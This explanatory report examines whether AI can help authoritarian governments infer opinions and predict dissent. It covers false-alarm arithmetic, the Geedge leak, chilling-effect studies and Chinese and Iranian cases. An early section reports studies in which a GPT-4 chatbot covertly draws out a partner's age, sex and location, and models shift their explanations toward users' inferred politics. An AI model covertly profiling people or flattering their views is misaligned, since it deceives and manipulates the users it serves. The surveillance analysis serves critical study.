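States often have easier ways to identify someone. If the law forces a platform to register users under their real names or hand over their internet addresses, the police don't need a model to guess who they are. These techniques matter more for accounts on foreign platforms, leaked archives and old posts whose authors thought nobody would connect them.

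### How a chatbot builds a picture of its user

A language model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far. If a man mentions his truck, his church and his worries about regulation, the model will use all of this to predict a helpful answer, even if no one has told it to work out his politics. Many chatbots also save notes between conversations, so information about a user can carry over to later ones.

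In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) tested how well two models could infer people's political views from their conversations with a chatbot. Thirty-eight American students used the chatbot for their everyday questions for two weeks, sending 90 messages each on average. GPT 4.1 Mini's inferences were at least somewhat accurate according to 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4's according to 45%. "Somewhat accurate" is a lenient standard, because people easily recognise themselves in a vague description. But the students had not set out to discuss politics, and when a model inferred their views accurately, its explanations of political topics moved closer to those views. This does not show whether the chatbot also becomes more persuasive.

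Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied how the notes ChatGPT saves about a user affect its later answers. Using new accounts, they posed as a Republican or a Democratic voter by expressing views on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. ChatGPT saved nothing when they only stated these views, even when they repeated them up to ten times. Once they discussed their reasons, it saved a detailed paragraph about the user's position on abortion. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. The answers focused more on the economy and local matters for the "Republican", and more on democracy and global matters for the "Democrat". The experiment shows that a few stated opinions can affect answers on unrelated subjects, but the model didn't have to infer much, because the researchers had chosen four of the clearest party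 markers in American politics.

A user can read these notes, but a model also forms estimates that it never writes down. As it processes a conversation, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a user's traits from these numbers. If the probe works on new conversations, the activations must contain information about those traits. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, did this for age, gender, education and economic status with a version of Meta's Llama 2. When they changed the activations directly, the model's answers changed to suit a different kind of user, which is good evidence that the model uses its estimates. The estimates may still be wrong, and Karadal and Keküllüoğlu cite several studies in which such estimates followed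 stereotypes.

A chatbot can also steer the conversation to find out more. Staab and colleagues had a GPT-4 chatbot make friendly conversation while secretly trying to learn its partner's age, sex and place of residence. Another copy of GPT-4 played the partner, with instructions not to reveal these things. The first chatbot still guessed correctly 59% of the time. The researchers simulated the partner for ethical reasons, and a real person might be more suspicious or more careless.

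### Predicting what someone will choose

Governments care about people's political opinions mainly because opinions help predict what people will do. One way to predict a person's choices is to build a "digital twin", a language model that is given a lot of information about that person and answers questions as they would.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave each transcript to a model, which acted as that person's "twin" and answered a long social survey. The twins matched about 69% of people's own answers. When people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched about 81% of their own earlier answers, so the twins were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Twins given only basic demographic facts, such as age and gender, reached about 71% on this relative measure,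 so much of the accuracy came from knowing the person's demographic group.

Peng, Toubia and colleagues (2025) got a weaker result in 19 studies comparing people with their simulated twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were simulated people built from demographic facts alone. The correlation between a person's answers and her twin's was only about 0.2, where 1 would mean that the twins ranked people perfectly and 0 that they were no help. The twins therefore accounted for roughly 4% (0.2 squared) of the differences between people.

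A twin can be right most of the time and still provide little information about the individual, because most people give the usual answer to most questions. Errors about individuals also tend to cancel out when averaged over a group. In Park and colleagues' study, the real and simulated average effects of five experiments had a correlation of 0.98, although five is a small number to base a correlation on.

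A ministry that wants to know whether a rise in fuel prices would anger a city needs only a prediction about the group, and AI might give it a usable one. Choosing which fifty people to detain requires accurate predictions about individuals, and the evidence that AI can make those is much weaker. All of these tests also used surveys and experiments in which nobody risked anything by answering.

### Decoding the brain

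Some systems recover language from brain activity. *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings* (Tang, LeBel and colleagues, 2023) used functional MRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain. Three volunteers each listened to stories in a scanner for 16 hours, and the researchers trained a model to link their brain activity to the meaning of the words. When the volunteers heard a new story, or silently imagined telling one, the system produced text that often kept the gist but got many of the words wrong.

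The decoder worked only with the volunteers' cooperation. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance, and volunteers could defeat their own decoder by silently listing animals or telling themselves a different story. Tang and Huth (2025) later cut the training for a new person to about an hour by using data from people they had already scanned, but the new person still had to spend that hour in the scanner, paying attention.

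Brain implants can recover more. Kunz and colleagues (2025) used electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement to decode sentences that four people with paralysis silently imagined saying. The method is meant to restore speech and requires brain surgery.

A brain decoder picks up what a person is hearing or putting into words at that moment, while a model that reads someone's posts estimates their lasting political opinions. A state can easily collect millions of posts without the writers knowing. It could force a prisoner into a brain scanner, but he could ruin the recording by moving his head. Even a perfect transcript of a minute of his thoughts might contain nothing about the government.

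### Faces, heartbeats and loyalty

Cameras can record people's faces without their cooperation, so claims about reading emotion or loyalty from faces are more worrying if true. In 2022 a research institute in Hefei, China, said it could use facial expressions and brain waves to gauge how Communist Party members responded to political education, but it soon took the announcement down.

There is little scientific support for claims that software can read people's emotions from their faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the research on whether faces reveal emotions. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but they often don't, and they make the same faces for other reasons, such as scowling in concentration. Expressions also differ between cultures and situations. Software that detects scowls very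 accurately may therefore still be wrong about whether a person is angry.

Signals from the body have a similar problem. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) found that the responses a polygraph records, such as sweating and changes in heart rate, are not unique to lying. An honest person who fears failing the test can produce them too. The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to screen government employees for spies and other security risks, though they could do better than chance in investigations of specific incidents.

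Loyalty is even harder to detect because it isn't an emotion. A loyal official may be bored by a speech, and a dissident may listen closely to mock it later. Training a loyalty detector would also require examples of people known to be loyal or disloyal, and under a harsh government most disloyal people pretend to be loyal. A detector trained on declared loyalty would learn to classify good pretenders as loyal, though it might still frighten the people being filmed.

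### From an attitude to an intention

An attitude is what someone thinks of the government, while an intention is a plan to act on that view. Most of the evidence above concerns attitudes, or traits such as age and party that correlate with them. None of these studies tested whether a model could predict who would join a protest. The digital twins come closest, but they only predicted answers and choices inside a study.

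Even people's own stated plans are a weak guide to what they will do. In the Hong Kong experiment by Cantoni and colleagues, 17% of the students planned a week ahead to march, but of the 401 who received no message about other people's plans, only 11 (less than 3%) reported going. A model that perfectly inferred the students' plans would therefore have flagged several students for every one who marched. Webb and Sheeran (2006) pooled 47 experiments on many kinds of behaviour and found a milder gap, with medium-to-large changes in intentions producing only small-to-medium changes in behaviour.

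A government can get better clues to people's intentions by watching what they do. Someone who books a bus, orders a thousand leaflets or asks friends where to meet has stated a plan or begun to carry it out. AI could help the police find such messages among millions, but it would be reading plans that people had written down. Since attending one protest made the Hong Kong students more likely to attend another, a record of who marched last time may also be a better predictor of who will march next than an estimate of who dislikes the government.

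Many people have no settled intention for AI to infer, because whether they join a protest depends on how many others do. Even if a model inferred a person's opinion of the government exactly, it would still have to predict what everyone else would do before it could predict whether that person would join.

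## Why finding rare dissenters produces false alarms

A model can only estimate how likely each person is to join a protest. It gives the police a score for each person, and someone has to decide how high a score is worth acting on. If the cutoff is lowered, the police catch more real opponents but also more harmless people. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". They argue that better AI can shift the trade-off but never remove it, which puts a "perfect" police state "mathematically out of reach".

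### The arithmetic of rare threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a "99 percent accurate" system screening a million people, ten of whom are real threats to the government. They don't define the 99%. It can't usefully mean the share of correct answers, because a program that cleared everybody would score 99.999% without catching anyone. Suppose instead that the system flags 99% of the threats (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

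On average, the system then catches 9.9 of the ten threats. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one in a thousand people on the list is a real threat, so its precision is about 0.1%. Bayes' rule gives the general formula:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of the population who are threats, here 0.00001. The numerator is the share of the population who are threats and get flagged, and the denominator is the share who get flagged, whether or not they are threats. When threats are this rare, 1% of everyone else is far more people than 99% of the threats.

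Even 99% accuracy is optimistic. GPT-4o's best score for inferring Americans' party was 0.83, even though it could read their political writing. A system that correctly classified 80% of threats and 80% of everyone else would flag about 200,000 people, including eight of the ten threats.

The share of false alarms also depends on whom the government is looking for. If it wants to find people who dislike it, and a fifth of the population does, the 80% system would be correct for half the people it flagged, and the 99% system for about 96%. But the 99% system would flag about 206,000 people, and false alarms would be common again if the police tried to pick out the few who would act.

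### Moving the cutoff

The trade-off is worse when the scores don't separate threats from harmless people well. Suppose each group's scores follow a bell curve, and the curves are just far enough apart for one cutoff to classify 99% of each group correctly. The table shows what happens at other cutoffs. The figures are calculated from these assumptions and don't describe any real system.

| Share of harmless people flagged | Harmless people flagged | Threats caught, out of 10 | Precision |
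|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | nearly 10 | 0.01% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 8.2 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 6.5 | 39% |

Reducing false alarms always means missing more threats, but here the trade-off is quite favorable to the government. If it accepts missing three or four of the ten threats, its list shrinks from about 10,000 people to about 17. The account-matching system built by Lermen and colleagues showed a similar trade-off on real data. It found fewer than half of the matches, but 99% of its answers were right.

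A better model could flag fewer harmless people without missing more threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, which is true of the formula but not of the numbers that go into it. It's harder for a government to know that its model has improved in this way. To check that a system wrongly flags only one harmless person in 100,000, the police would need records of several hundred thousand people they knew to be harmless, and they would have only a handful of real threats to test it on. Real scores also may not follow a bell curve that far from the average. The highest-scoring harmless people might include journalists and researchers who talk to dissidents for work.

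### Checking the flagged people again

Police can reduce false alarms by testing people more than once. Before any test, the odds that a given person is a threat are about 1 to 100,000. A flag from the 99% system multiplies those odds by 99 (0.99 divided by 0.01), to about 1 to 1,000. If the police then ran a second, independent check of the same quality on the 10,000 people flagged, about 100 harmless people would remain flagged alongside the real threats, who would make up about 9% of the group. A third such check would leave about one harmless person and raise the share of real threats to about 91%.

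"Independent" means that a harmless person who fails one check is no more likely than other harmless people to fail the next. Real checks are unlikely to meet this condition. A novelist writing about a coup might read about explosives, email exiles and visit the street where the parliament stands. Checks on her browsing, contacts and movements would all flag her because of the same research. If the second check wrongly flagged half of the harmless people who had failed the first, 5,000 of them would remain, and precision would be only about 0.2%. An informer or a search of her flat might clear her, but these methods cost more and can also be wrong.

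Following up on flagged people still matters, because AI makes it cheaper. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that a government has to choose between letting the algorithm act alone, which turns small error rates into thousands of wrongful actions, and having people verify each alert, which creates a backlog. A language model could do much of the reading that causes the backlog. Lermen and colleagues paid one to four dollars for each attempt to identify a forum user. At that price, checking all 10,000 people on the list would cost $10,000 to $40,000. The model might repeat many of the first system's mistakes, but it could catch obvious ones, such as flagging a man because he shares a name with a wanted activist.

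The police can also start with a smaller group. If they look only at 1,000 people who are in touch with known activists, and 50 of these are threats, the base rate is 5% and the same 99% system has a precision of about 84%. However, they would miss people with no ties to known activists. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for identifying known individuals, filtering predictable content and sorting leads for human reviewers, but they regard judging millions of strangers as a different kind of task. Screening strangers can still lead to work on known individuals, since anyone the system flags becomes a suspect whom the police can investigate by ordinary means.

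### Rulers who accept false alarms

A ruler who detains everyone on a list with a precision of 0.1% detains about 1,000 harmless people for each real threat. This makes sense to him only if he thinks missing one threat would harm him more than detaining those 1,000 people. An elected government with independent courts would find those detentions hard to justify, but a ruler who fears losing power and faces no courts might not.

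Xinjiang, in western China, shows how many harmless people a government may be willing to detain. Human Rights Watch (2020) analysed a leaked list from Aksu prefecture of people picked out by the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police data system. The organisation is confident that all of them were Uyghurs, and it concluded that the authorities had detained the vast majority for everyday lawful behaviour. According to DW, this included phoning relatives abroad, having no fixed address and seeming "generally untrustworthy", and only about 10% of the people on the list were suspected of terrorism. The detentions took place between mid-2016 and late 2018, with well over 100 on the busiest day, according to Human Rights Watch.

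The 10% doesn't measure the system's precision, because the list covers people who ended up in detention and omits anyone the system flagged but officials let go. Someone suspected of terrorism may also be innocent, and officials made the final decision in each case. But if the purpose was to subdue the Uyghurs as a group, many flags that a statistician would call false alarms were not mistakes from the government's point of view. Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019) reports that the Chinese government dismissed an earlier leak about the camps and the surveillance programme as a fabrication.

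Even police who see that a lead is wrong may still act on it. The Intercept (2021) describes an order to officers in Ürümqi, the capital of Xinjiang, to investigate a group on the messaging app WeChat that was organising trips. They picked up one person, a Uyghur who had no criminal record and had never heard of the group. The police wrote that they did not suspect him, but they confiscated his phone.

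Low precision is a bigger problem for a government that wants to arrest only the organisers. If it detained fifty people at random from the list of about 10,000, it would have about a one in twenty chance of catching even one of the ten threats. To catch nearly all of them, it would have to detain everyone on the list, and the anger of 10,000 families could bring more people onto the streets than the arrests removed. The government might still gain if people overestimated what the system could do, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call the "panopticon bluff".

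### Distorted data

Calculations like these treat the system's accuracy as fixed, but people change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. Anastasopoulos and Lian compare this to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If certain words or routes attract attention, people use code words, leave their phones at home or move to private chats, and a model trained on last month's data becomes less accurate.

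Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a paper that calls a similar problem the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma". The more a government represses people, the less they reveal in what they write, so its AI has less to learn from. The paper found that AI used for censorship became less accurate where there had been more repression, and did worse in a crisis, when a government needs it most.

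However, a dissident who evades the police by moving from public posts to a private chat also hides from people who might have joined her if they had known she agreed with them. Her public dissent has fallen even though the system never found her. Avoiding surveillance can also look suspicious. According to DW, repeatedly switching off a phone was one of the behaviours that got people in Aksu flagged.

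Officials may also distort the data, under-reporting trouble when their superiors demand stability and inflating the threat when their superiors demand vigilance. Companies that sell surveillance systems have a reason to overstate how well they work. These distortions are plausible, but they were just as likely with informers and paper files. A central government could bypass some local officials by running its own system on raw phone records, but it would still rely on them to find out whether the people it flagged were threats.

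Anastasopoulos and Lian also see signs of the dilemma in Chinese regulation. Since March 2022, large platforms have had to file details of any recommendation algorithm that could affect public opinion or mobilise people, and major changes can trigger a security review. This is evidence that the Chinese government cares how companies such as Tencent and ByteDance set up their algorithms, but it is much weaker evidence of where the police set their own cutoffs.

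### Health codes and the protests of 2022

The main case study in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* is China's Health Code, an app-based system that gave people a green, yellow or red code during the Covid-19 pandemic. The colour could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Some people's codes turned red and they had to quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. In 2022, local officials in Henan province reportedly turned rural bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. The depositors were trying to recover their money after a corruption scandal.

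Anger at the restrictions grew. In October 2022 banners attacking the "dictator" appeared on a bridge in Beijing, and in November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to filter. On 7 December the government announced its biggest easing of the rules since the pandemic began, though the authorities also detained or pressured some protesters. Anastasopoulos and Lian use "threshold whiplash" to describe this pattern, in which a government tightens control until people push back, then abruptly loosens it and tries to repair the damage.

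The case supports Anastasopoulos and Lian's general point that rigid automated control can cause resentment, but it is weak evidence about predicting dissent. The Health Code was meant to find people who might be infected. Officials in Henan seem to have known who the depositors were and used the code against them on purpose, so the red codes were an abuse of the system rather than statistical errors. A protest over the frozen accounts took place anyway and ended in violence. The November protesters were angry about lockdowns that also confined people whose codes were correct. Anastasopoulos and Lian themselves say that economic and administrative strain contributed to the decision to ease the rules.

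Their Iranian example is about enforcement rather than false alarms. After the 2022 protests, Iran installed AI-driven cameras to catch women who broke the rules on head coverings. Violations were common and visible, which avoids the base-rate problem, but many women kept breaking the rules. The cameras also did not prevent the huge protests of January 2026, which the government put down with extreme violence. The summary of Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, makes the broader point that "seeing is not enforcing", because a ruler still depends on people who may shirk, disobey or defect.

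### What the Geedge documents show

Some of the best public evidence of attempts to predict dissent with language models comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system. In September 2025, about 600 gigabytes of files from Geedge and a partner laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences leaked online, including source code, work logs and internal messages. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* reports that the files show Geedge serving governments in Xinjiang and other parts of China and exporting its technology to Myanmar, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Kazakhstan.

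The evidence on prediction comes from minutes and progress reports that Benson and Goldstein (2026) of Vanderbilt University analysed in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*. Geedge's researchers were exploring how language models could combine location histories, social ties, browsing activity and other intercepted data. They discussed linking people's movements to their online activity in real time, and wanted to build profiles of people they considered "harmful". NDTV Profit's *China Explores AI To Predict Potential Dissenters, Leaked Documents Show* quotes meeting records in which employees discussed using AI to "identify their intent".

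According to the New York Times report carried by Business Standard, this work took place in early 2024 and appears to have been at the research stage. The 2024 documents mention "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that train and run AI models. The researchers then turned to knowledge graphs, an older method that stores people, places and the links between them as a network. They also looked for ways to get more out of the Nvidia A800 chips they already had.

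None of these accounts gives an error rate or an example of a successful prediction. NDTV Profit says there is no evidence that Geedge has deployed the predictive system, and Benson and Goldstein say its capabilities are unclear. The most recent documents date from 2024, so they can't show what Geedge has done since.

Other claims about Geedge are interpretation. Benson told the New York Times that the researchers "were trying to predict what citizens might do next and with whom". That is a reasonable reading of "identify their intent", but predicting intent is much harder than setting out to do it. NDTV's *Chinese Tech Firm Uses AI To Profile Citizens, Predict 'Potential' Risk* overstated the case by describing the company as "on the verge" of turning science fiction into reality. The idea isn't new, since Human Rights Watch had already described a Chinese "Police Cloud" designed to track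 and predict the activities of activists and dissidents.

The chip shortage is better documented than its effects. Benson and Goldstein, who argue for stricter US export controls, infer from the timing that earlier controls slowed Geedge down. The documents partly support this, since the researchers complained about chips and then changed their methods. But the claim that the controls were "quietly suffocating Beijing's surveillance ambitions" goes well beyond one company's records. The claim that the most ambitious version would probably need better chips than China can acquire comes from US officials, not from the documents. The officials also say that Geedge has enough chips for its current products, as Business Standard reports.

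The change of method may also have been less of a setback for Geedge than it seems. With a network of who knows whom, police can start from known activists and search among their contacts, where the base rate of dissent is higher and false alarms are fewer.

### Forecasting unrest in a country

Unrest is much more common among countries than serious threats are among individuals. *A Global Early-Warning System for Political Instability Using Machine Learning* (2026), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, used data on 265 countries and territories from 2000 to 2023. Each of its 5,830 records covered one country in one year, and 662 of them (11.36%) included an instability event. The best model reached an AUC of 0.95, which means it would give a randomly chosen unstable record a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one 95% of the time. According to the preprint, the system can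 identify risks 6 to 12 months ahead.

If the scores followed bell curves, a model with that AUC could catch about 88% of the unstable records while wrongly flagging about 12% of the stable ones. Nearly half of its warnings would be right. With the same accuracy, a search for ten threats among a million people would catch about nine of the ten but flag more than 120,000 people. The share of correct warnings falls almost entirely because threats are much rarer in that population than unstable records are in the model's data.

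The score of 0.95 probably makes the forecasts look more useful than they are. The strongest predictors included population size and income per person, which change slowly. A model can score well by separating countries that are usually unstable from those that rarely are, without predicting the year trouble will start. National statistics also don't capture the small changes that can lead a crowd to riot.

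Both governments and activists can use such forecasts. Machine Learning for Peace, a project that aims to support democracy, forecasts major political events in more than 60 countries from tens of millions of news articles and offers its tools to activists. A government that expects unrest in a province could lower fuel prices or cut off the internet there without knowing who the dissenters are.

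## How the belief that one is being read deters people

A government can frighten its opponents if they believe it can identify them, even when it can't do so reliably. False alarms make AI a poor guide to whom to arrest, but they matter less if the government mainly wants people to keep quiet.

### Weighing the risk

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to join a banned march. She thinks cameras have a 50% chance of identifying her and that one in ten identified marchers will lose their jobs, so she puts her risk of losing her job at 5%. If the cameras actually identify only one marcher in a hundred, the true risk is 0.1%, but she will still base her decision on the 5%.

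A potential protester marches if B > p × q × C, where B is what marching is worth to her, p is how likely she thinks cameras are to identify her, q is the chance that identification leads to punishment, and C is how bad the punishment would be. A government can raise p by buying better cameras or by convincing people that it already has them. It can raise q and C through its courts and police, without any AI.

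To deter her, the threat must also make staying at home safer than marching. If people who stay at home face the same punishment with probability s, only the difference, (p × q − s) × C, deters her. A system that picked people at random would not deter anyone who understood it, because obeying would not protect them. False alarms can therefore weaken deterrence, but only if people know about them.

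Publicised punishments can raise p well beyond the places that have cameras. Global Voices reports that a 15-year-old Russian called Sonya wrote "Navalny", the name of the late opposition leader, on a bus stop in February 2026. Police were monitoring the district, and in June she was sentenced to 70 hours of compulsory labour. Someone who hears about her case may become more careful even in a town with no cameras. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* (2026) predicts that AI will make punishment much more certain, with systems that notice any offence and fine the offender at once.

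The same announcement of surveillance can affect people very differently. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Stop the Chill* (2026) notes that in 2025 the US State Department announced it would use AI to scrutinise foreign students' social media accounts. A student who could lose her visa has more to fear from this than an American classmate who shares her opinions.

Daymude, Axelrod and Forrest (2025), in *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship*, modelled people who weigh speaking their minds against avoiding punishment, under an authority that adjusts its policy in response to what they do. For every population in the model, some policy will silence it. But if people are willing to withstand punishment early on, an authority that starts out moderate may take a long time to silence them, or never do so.

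People may go quiet because they fear punishment, because they want to conform to what they think most others believe, or because they have stopped trusting one another. A man who would risk arrest may still not ask a colleague to join him if the colleague might report him. Even if encryption can make it harder for the police to read his message, the colleague can still show it to them.

### Wikipedia after the Snowden leaks

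In June 2013, newspapers used documents leaked by Edward Snowden to reveal that the US National Security Agency (NSA) was running a large online surveillance programme called PRISM. The programme already existed, so the leaks mainly changed what the public knew. This makes them a good test of whether the belief that one is being watched is enough to affect behaviour.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) examined whether people avoided reading about terrorism after the leaks. Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a government monitoring list, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014, totaling more than 81 million. He then fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after. This method, called an interrupted time series, can show both a sudden drop in views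 and a change in their trend.

Monthly views immediately dropped by just under 25%. They had been rising by about 41,000 a month, and then began falling by about 26,000 a month. These figures exclude the article on Hamas, which drew huge numbers of readers during two wars in Gaza.

Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell by about 15% that June, so Penney attributes only about 10 percentage points of the drop to the subject of terrorism. He also compared the 30 most privacy-sensitive articles with articles about domestic security agencies, which readers had less reason to avoid. The sensitive articles lost about 26% of their views and the others about 19%. After he corrected for correlation between neighbouring months, the losses were 25% and 7%. The downward turn appeared only in the terrorism articles.

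The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praises the care of Penney's study but points out that it counted only desktop views while readers were moving to phones. That shift could explain some of the long decline, though the articles about security agencies should have lost desktop readers too. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the drop. Penney had no true control group because the news reached everyone at once.

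In a separate study that Penney cites, Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches for privacy-sensitive terms fell by about 5% after the leaks. The two studies are fairly good evidence that some people avoided lawful reading because they thought the government might notice. But reading about dirty bombs isn't dissent, and few Americans expected to go to prison for it. Under a harsher government the effect could be much larger, or most people might already have stopped reading such material.

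### Experiments with reminders

Elizabeth Stoycheff's *Under Surveillance* (2016) tested the role of conformity. She reminded a randomly chosen subset of 255 participants of government surveillance, then showed all of them a fictional Facebook post about US airstrikes against the Islamic State group and asked how willing they were to voice an opinion on it. According to Elektor Magazine's *Online Surveillance Has Chilling Effect, Study Finds*, participants who supported or tolerated surveillance, who made up most of the sample, were more willing to speak when they thought most people agreed with them and less willing when they thought they were in the minority.

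If this result is right, surveillance can deter people from voicing minority opinions even when they approve of the surveillance. But the sample was small for an analysis that splits people by their attitude to surveillance, and people who say they would comment on an invented post may not comment on a real one.

*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2025) reports a larger test in Kazakhstan, where security forces had killed hundreds of people during mass protests in January 2022. Karpa randomly assigned 5,025 people to read a reminder that the government might be able to access information about their online activity, an assurance that encryption protected their answers, or neither. He then asked them whether joining protests for political change was justified, and asked two questions about Russia and its invasion of Ukraine.

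The reminder raised the share of people who chose "prefer not to answer" by 3.3 percentage points on average, mostly because of the question about protest. In the comparison group, 29% declined to answer that question, and the reminder added about four points. It had no effect on a harmless question about working hours. Among those who still answered the protest question, about 45% called protest justified without the reminder and 44% with it, so a pollster who ignored the refusals would have missed the effect.

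People who followed foreign media reacted most, with a rise of 6.1 points compared with 0.9 for everyone else. They were more outspoken to begin with. Karpa suggests they know better which topics are dangerous, but he notes that the others may already have been too guarded for a reminder to make much difference. If outspoken people are also the ones who would speak up first, a small average effect could hide a larger loss of potential leaders.

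Everyone in the study already lived under surveillance, so the 3.3 points measure the effect of one more reminder of it. The total effect of Kazakhstan's surveillance could be far larger. But Karpa measured silence in a survey and didn't test whether anyone skipped a protest.

The effect of repeated reminders of data collection might wear off or build up. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues (2026) sent 827 Swiss internet users 19 prompts over six weeks. Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, and a random 70% of the prompts drew attention to data collection. One article described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared that the data could be used against them under abortion bans. The version that didn't mention surveillance only reported a new abortion ban.

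After a surveillance prompt, people's comfort with sharing their opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information fell by 13%, and the odds that they would disclose something personal fell by 23%. But their sense of being watched rose by only 0.04 points, also on a five-point scale, which might not account for the whole drop in comfort. Reading about women in danger of prosecution could also have made abortion itself seem riskier to discuss.

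Festic and colleagues found no reliable sign that people who received more surveillance prompts over the six weeks were less comfortable overall. This is weak evidence against a lasting effect, because nearly everyone received a similar number of prompts.

Neither Karpa nor Festic and colleagues tested whether people fear an AI reader more than a human one. Schlund and Zitek (2024) came closer with the four experiments in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. Between 107 and 814 people took part in each, and they recalled being monitored, came up with ideas under observation or imagined working in a call centre. Participants generally felt less free under an algorithm than under a person and criticised the monitoring more. In two of the experiments they also said they were more inclined to resist. The experiments didn't involve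 politics or a risk of arrest, but they suggest that replacing a human watcher with AI could provoke people as well as quieten them.

### Informers and trust

By the end, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had roughly one informer for every hundred inhabitants, placed among people's colleagues, neighbours and friends. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) examined how this affected the places where informers were most common. Simply comparing heavily and lightly watched places would be misleading, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state.

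Lichter and colleagues studied the effects of Stasi spying by comparing neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. The Stasi's district offices differed in how intensively they recruited, so these counties could have quite different numbers of informers for administrative reasons. If the counties were otherwise alike, later differences between them are probably due to the spying. The study found that people in the more heavily watched counties trusted other people and institutions less after German reunification. They also had lower incomes and were more exposed to unemployment.

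The damage to trust outlasted the Stasi, so past surveillance can affect people even when they don't fear a present threat. But the study doesn't show how much this distrust reduced protest. The Leipzig demonstrations of 1989 went ahead even though East Germany had many informers.

AI might do less damage of this kind, since people whose messages a machine reads have not been betrayed by their friends. But it could do more if activists learn that some members of their online group are fake people run by software, because they would then have reason to suspect every newcomer.

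### Surveillance and protest in China

Two studies of China look at what governments and crowds did rather than survey answers. Xu (2021) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that a dictator who doesn't know who opposes him has to buy off the population as a whole, for example with public services. Once digital surveillance identifies his most determined opponents, he can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

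Chinese counties acquired digital surveillance systems at different times, so Xu tested this by comparing changes in counties that had acquired one with changes over the same period in counties that had not, a method called difference-in-differences. After acquiring the systems, local governments spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. The comparison shows that surveillance caused these changes only if the counties would otherwise have followed similar paths. It would be misleading if officials installed the systems first where they expected trouble. Xu's results also concern how governments use surveillance, so the increase in arrests does not show that other people were deterred.

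In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied protest more directly, combining records of facial-recognition purchases by Chinese local governments with data on unrest. Places with more unrest may buy more cameras, which could make cameras appear to cause unrest. To separate the effect of unrest on purchases from the effect of cameras on unrest, the researchers used the weather, because fewer people protest in bad weather and the weather is unrelated to local politics.

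"AI-tocracy" found that when the weather led to more unrest, local governments in China then bought more facial recognition technology. Weather that would normally bring people onto the streets also produced less unrest in places that had already bought more of it. This is the best evidence here that AI-based surveillance reduces public protest. But the purchases were not random, and a city that bought cameras might also have hired more riot police or censored more news of protests. The result also doesn't show whether people stayed at home out of fear or because the police had already detained the organisers.

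### Can a bluff last?

In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the fear of being read is fragile. Governments and technology companies exaggerate what AI can do, and people censor themselves far more than the state's real ability to watch them would warrant. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this extra self-censorship a "dictator's dividend", but argue that fear can quickly turn into anger once people see the system fail. People who feign loyalty also mislead their rulers about how much discontent there is.

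Iran is one of their main examples, because its cameras failed to enforce the dress code or prevent the January 2026 protests. They write that millions of people took part across all 31 provinces, and that the crackdown may have killed more than 30,000.

These events show that the cameras didn't deter everyone, but they're weaker evidence that a bluff stopped working. Many Iranian women had defied the dress code during the 2022 protests, before the government installed the cameras, so they didn't need to see the system fail before defying the code. The killings also gave people a much stronger reason to be afraid than any camera could. In the calculation above, a visible failure lowers p, the believed chance of detection, but a government can make up for it by raising C.

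Anastasopoulos and Lian also cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who saw an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it. Those people could choose whether to use the algorithm, but a citizen can't opt out of a police system that makes mistakes. If she can't appeal, an error-prone system may worry her more than an accurate one.

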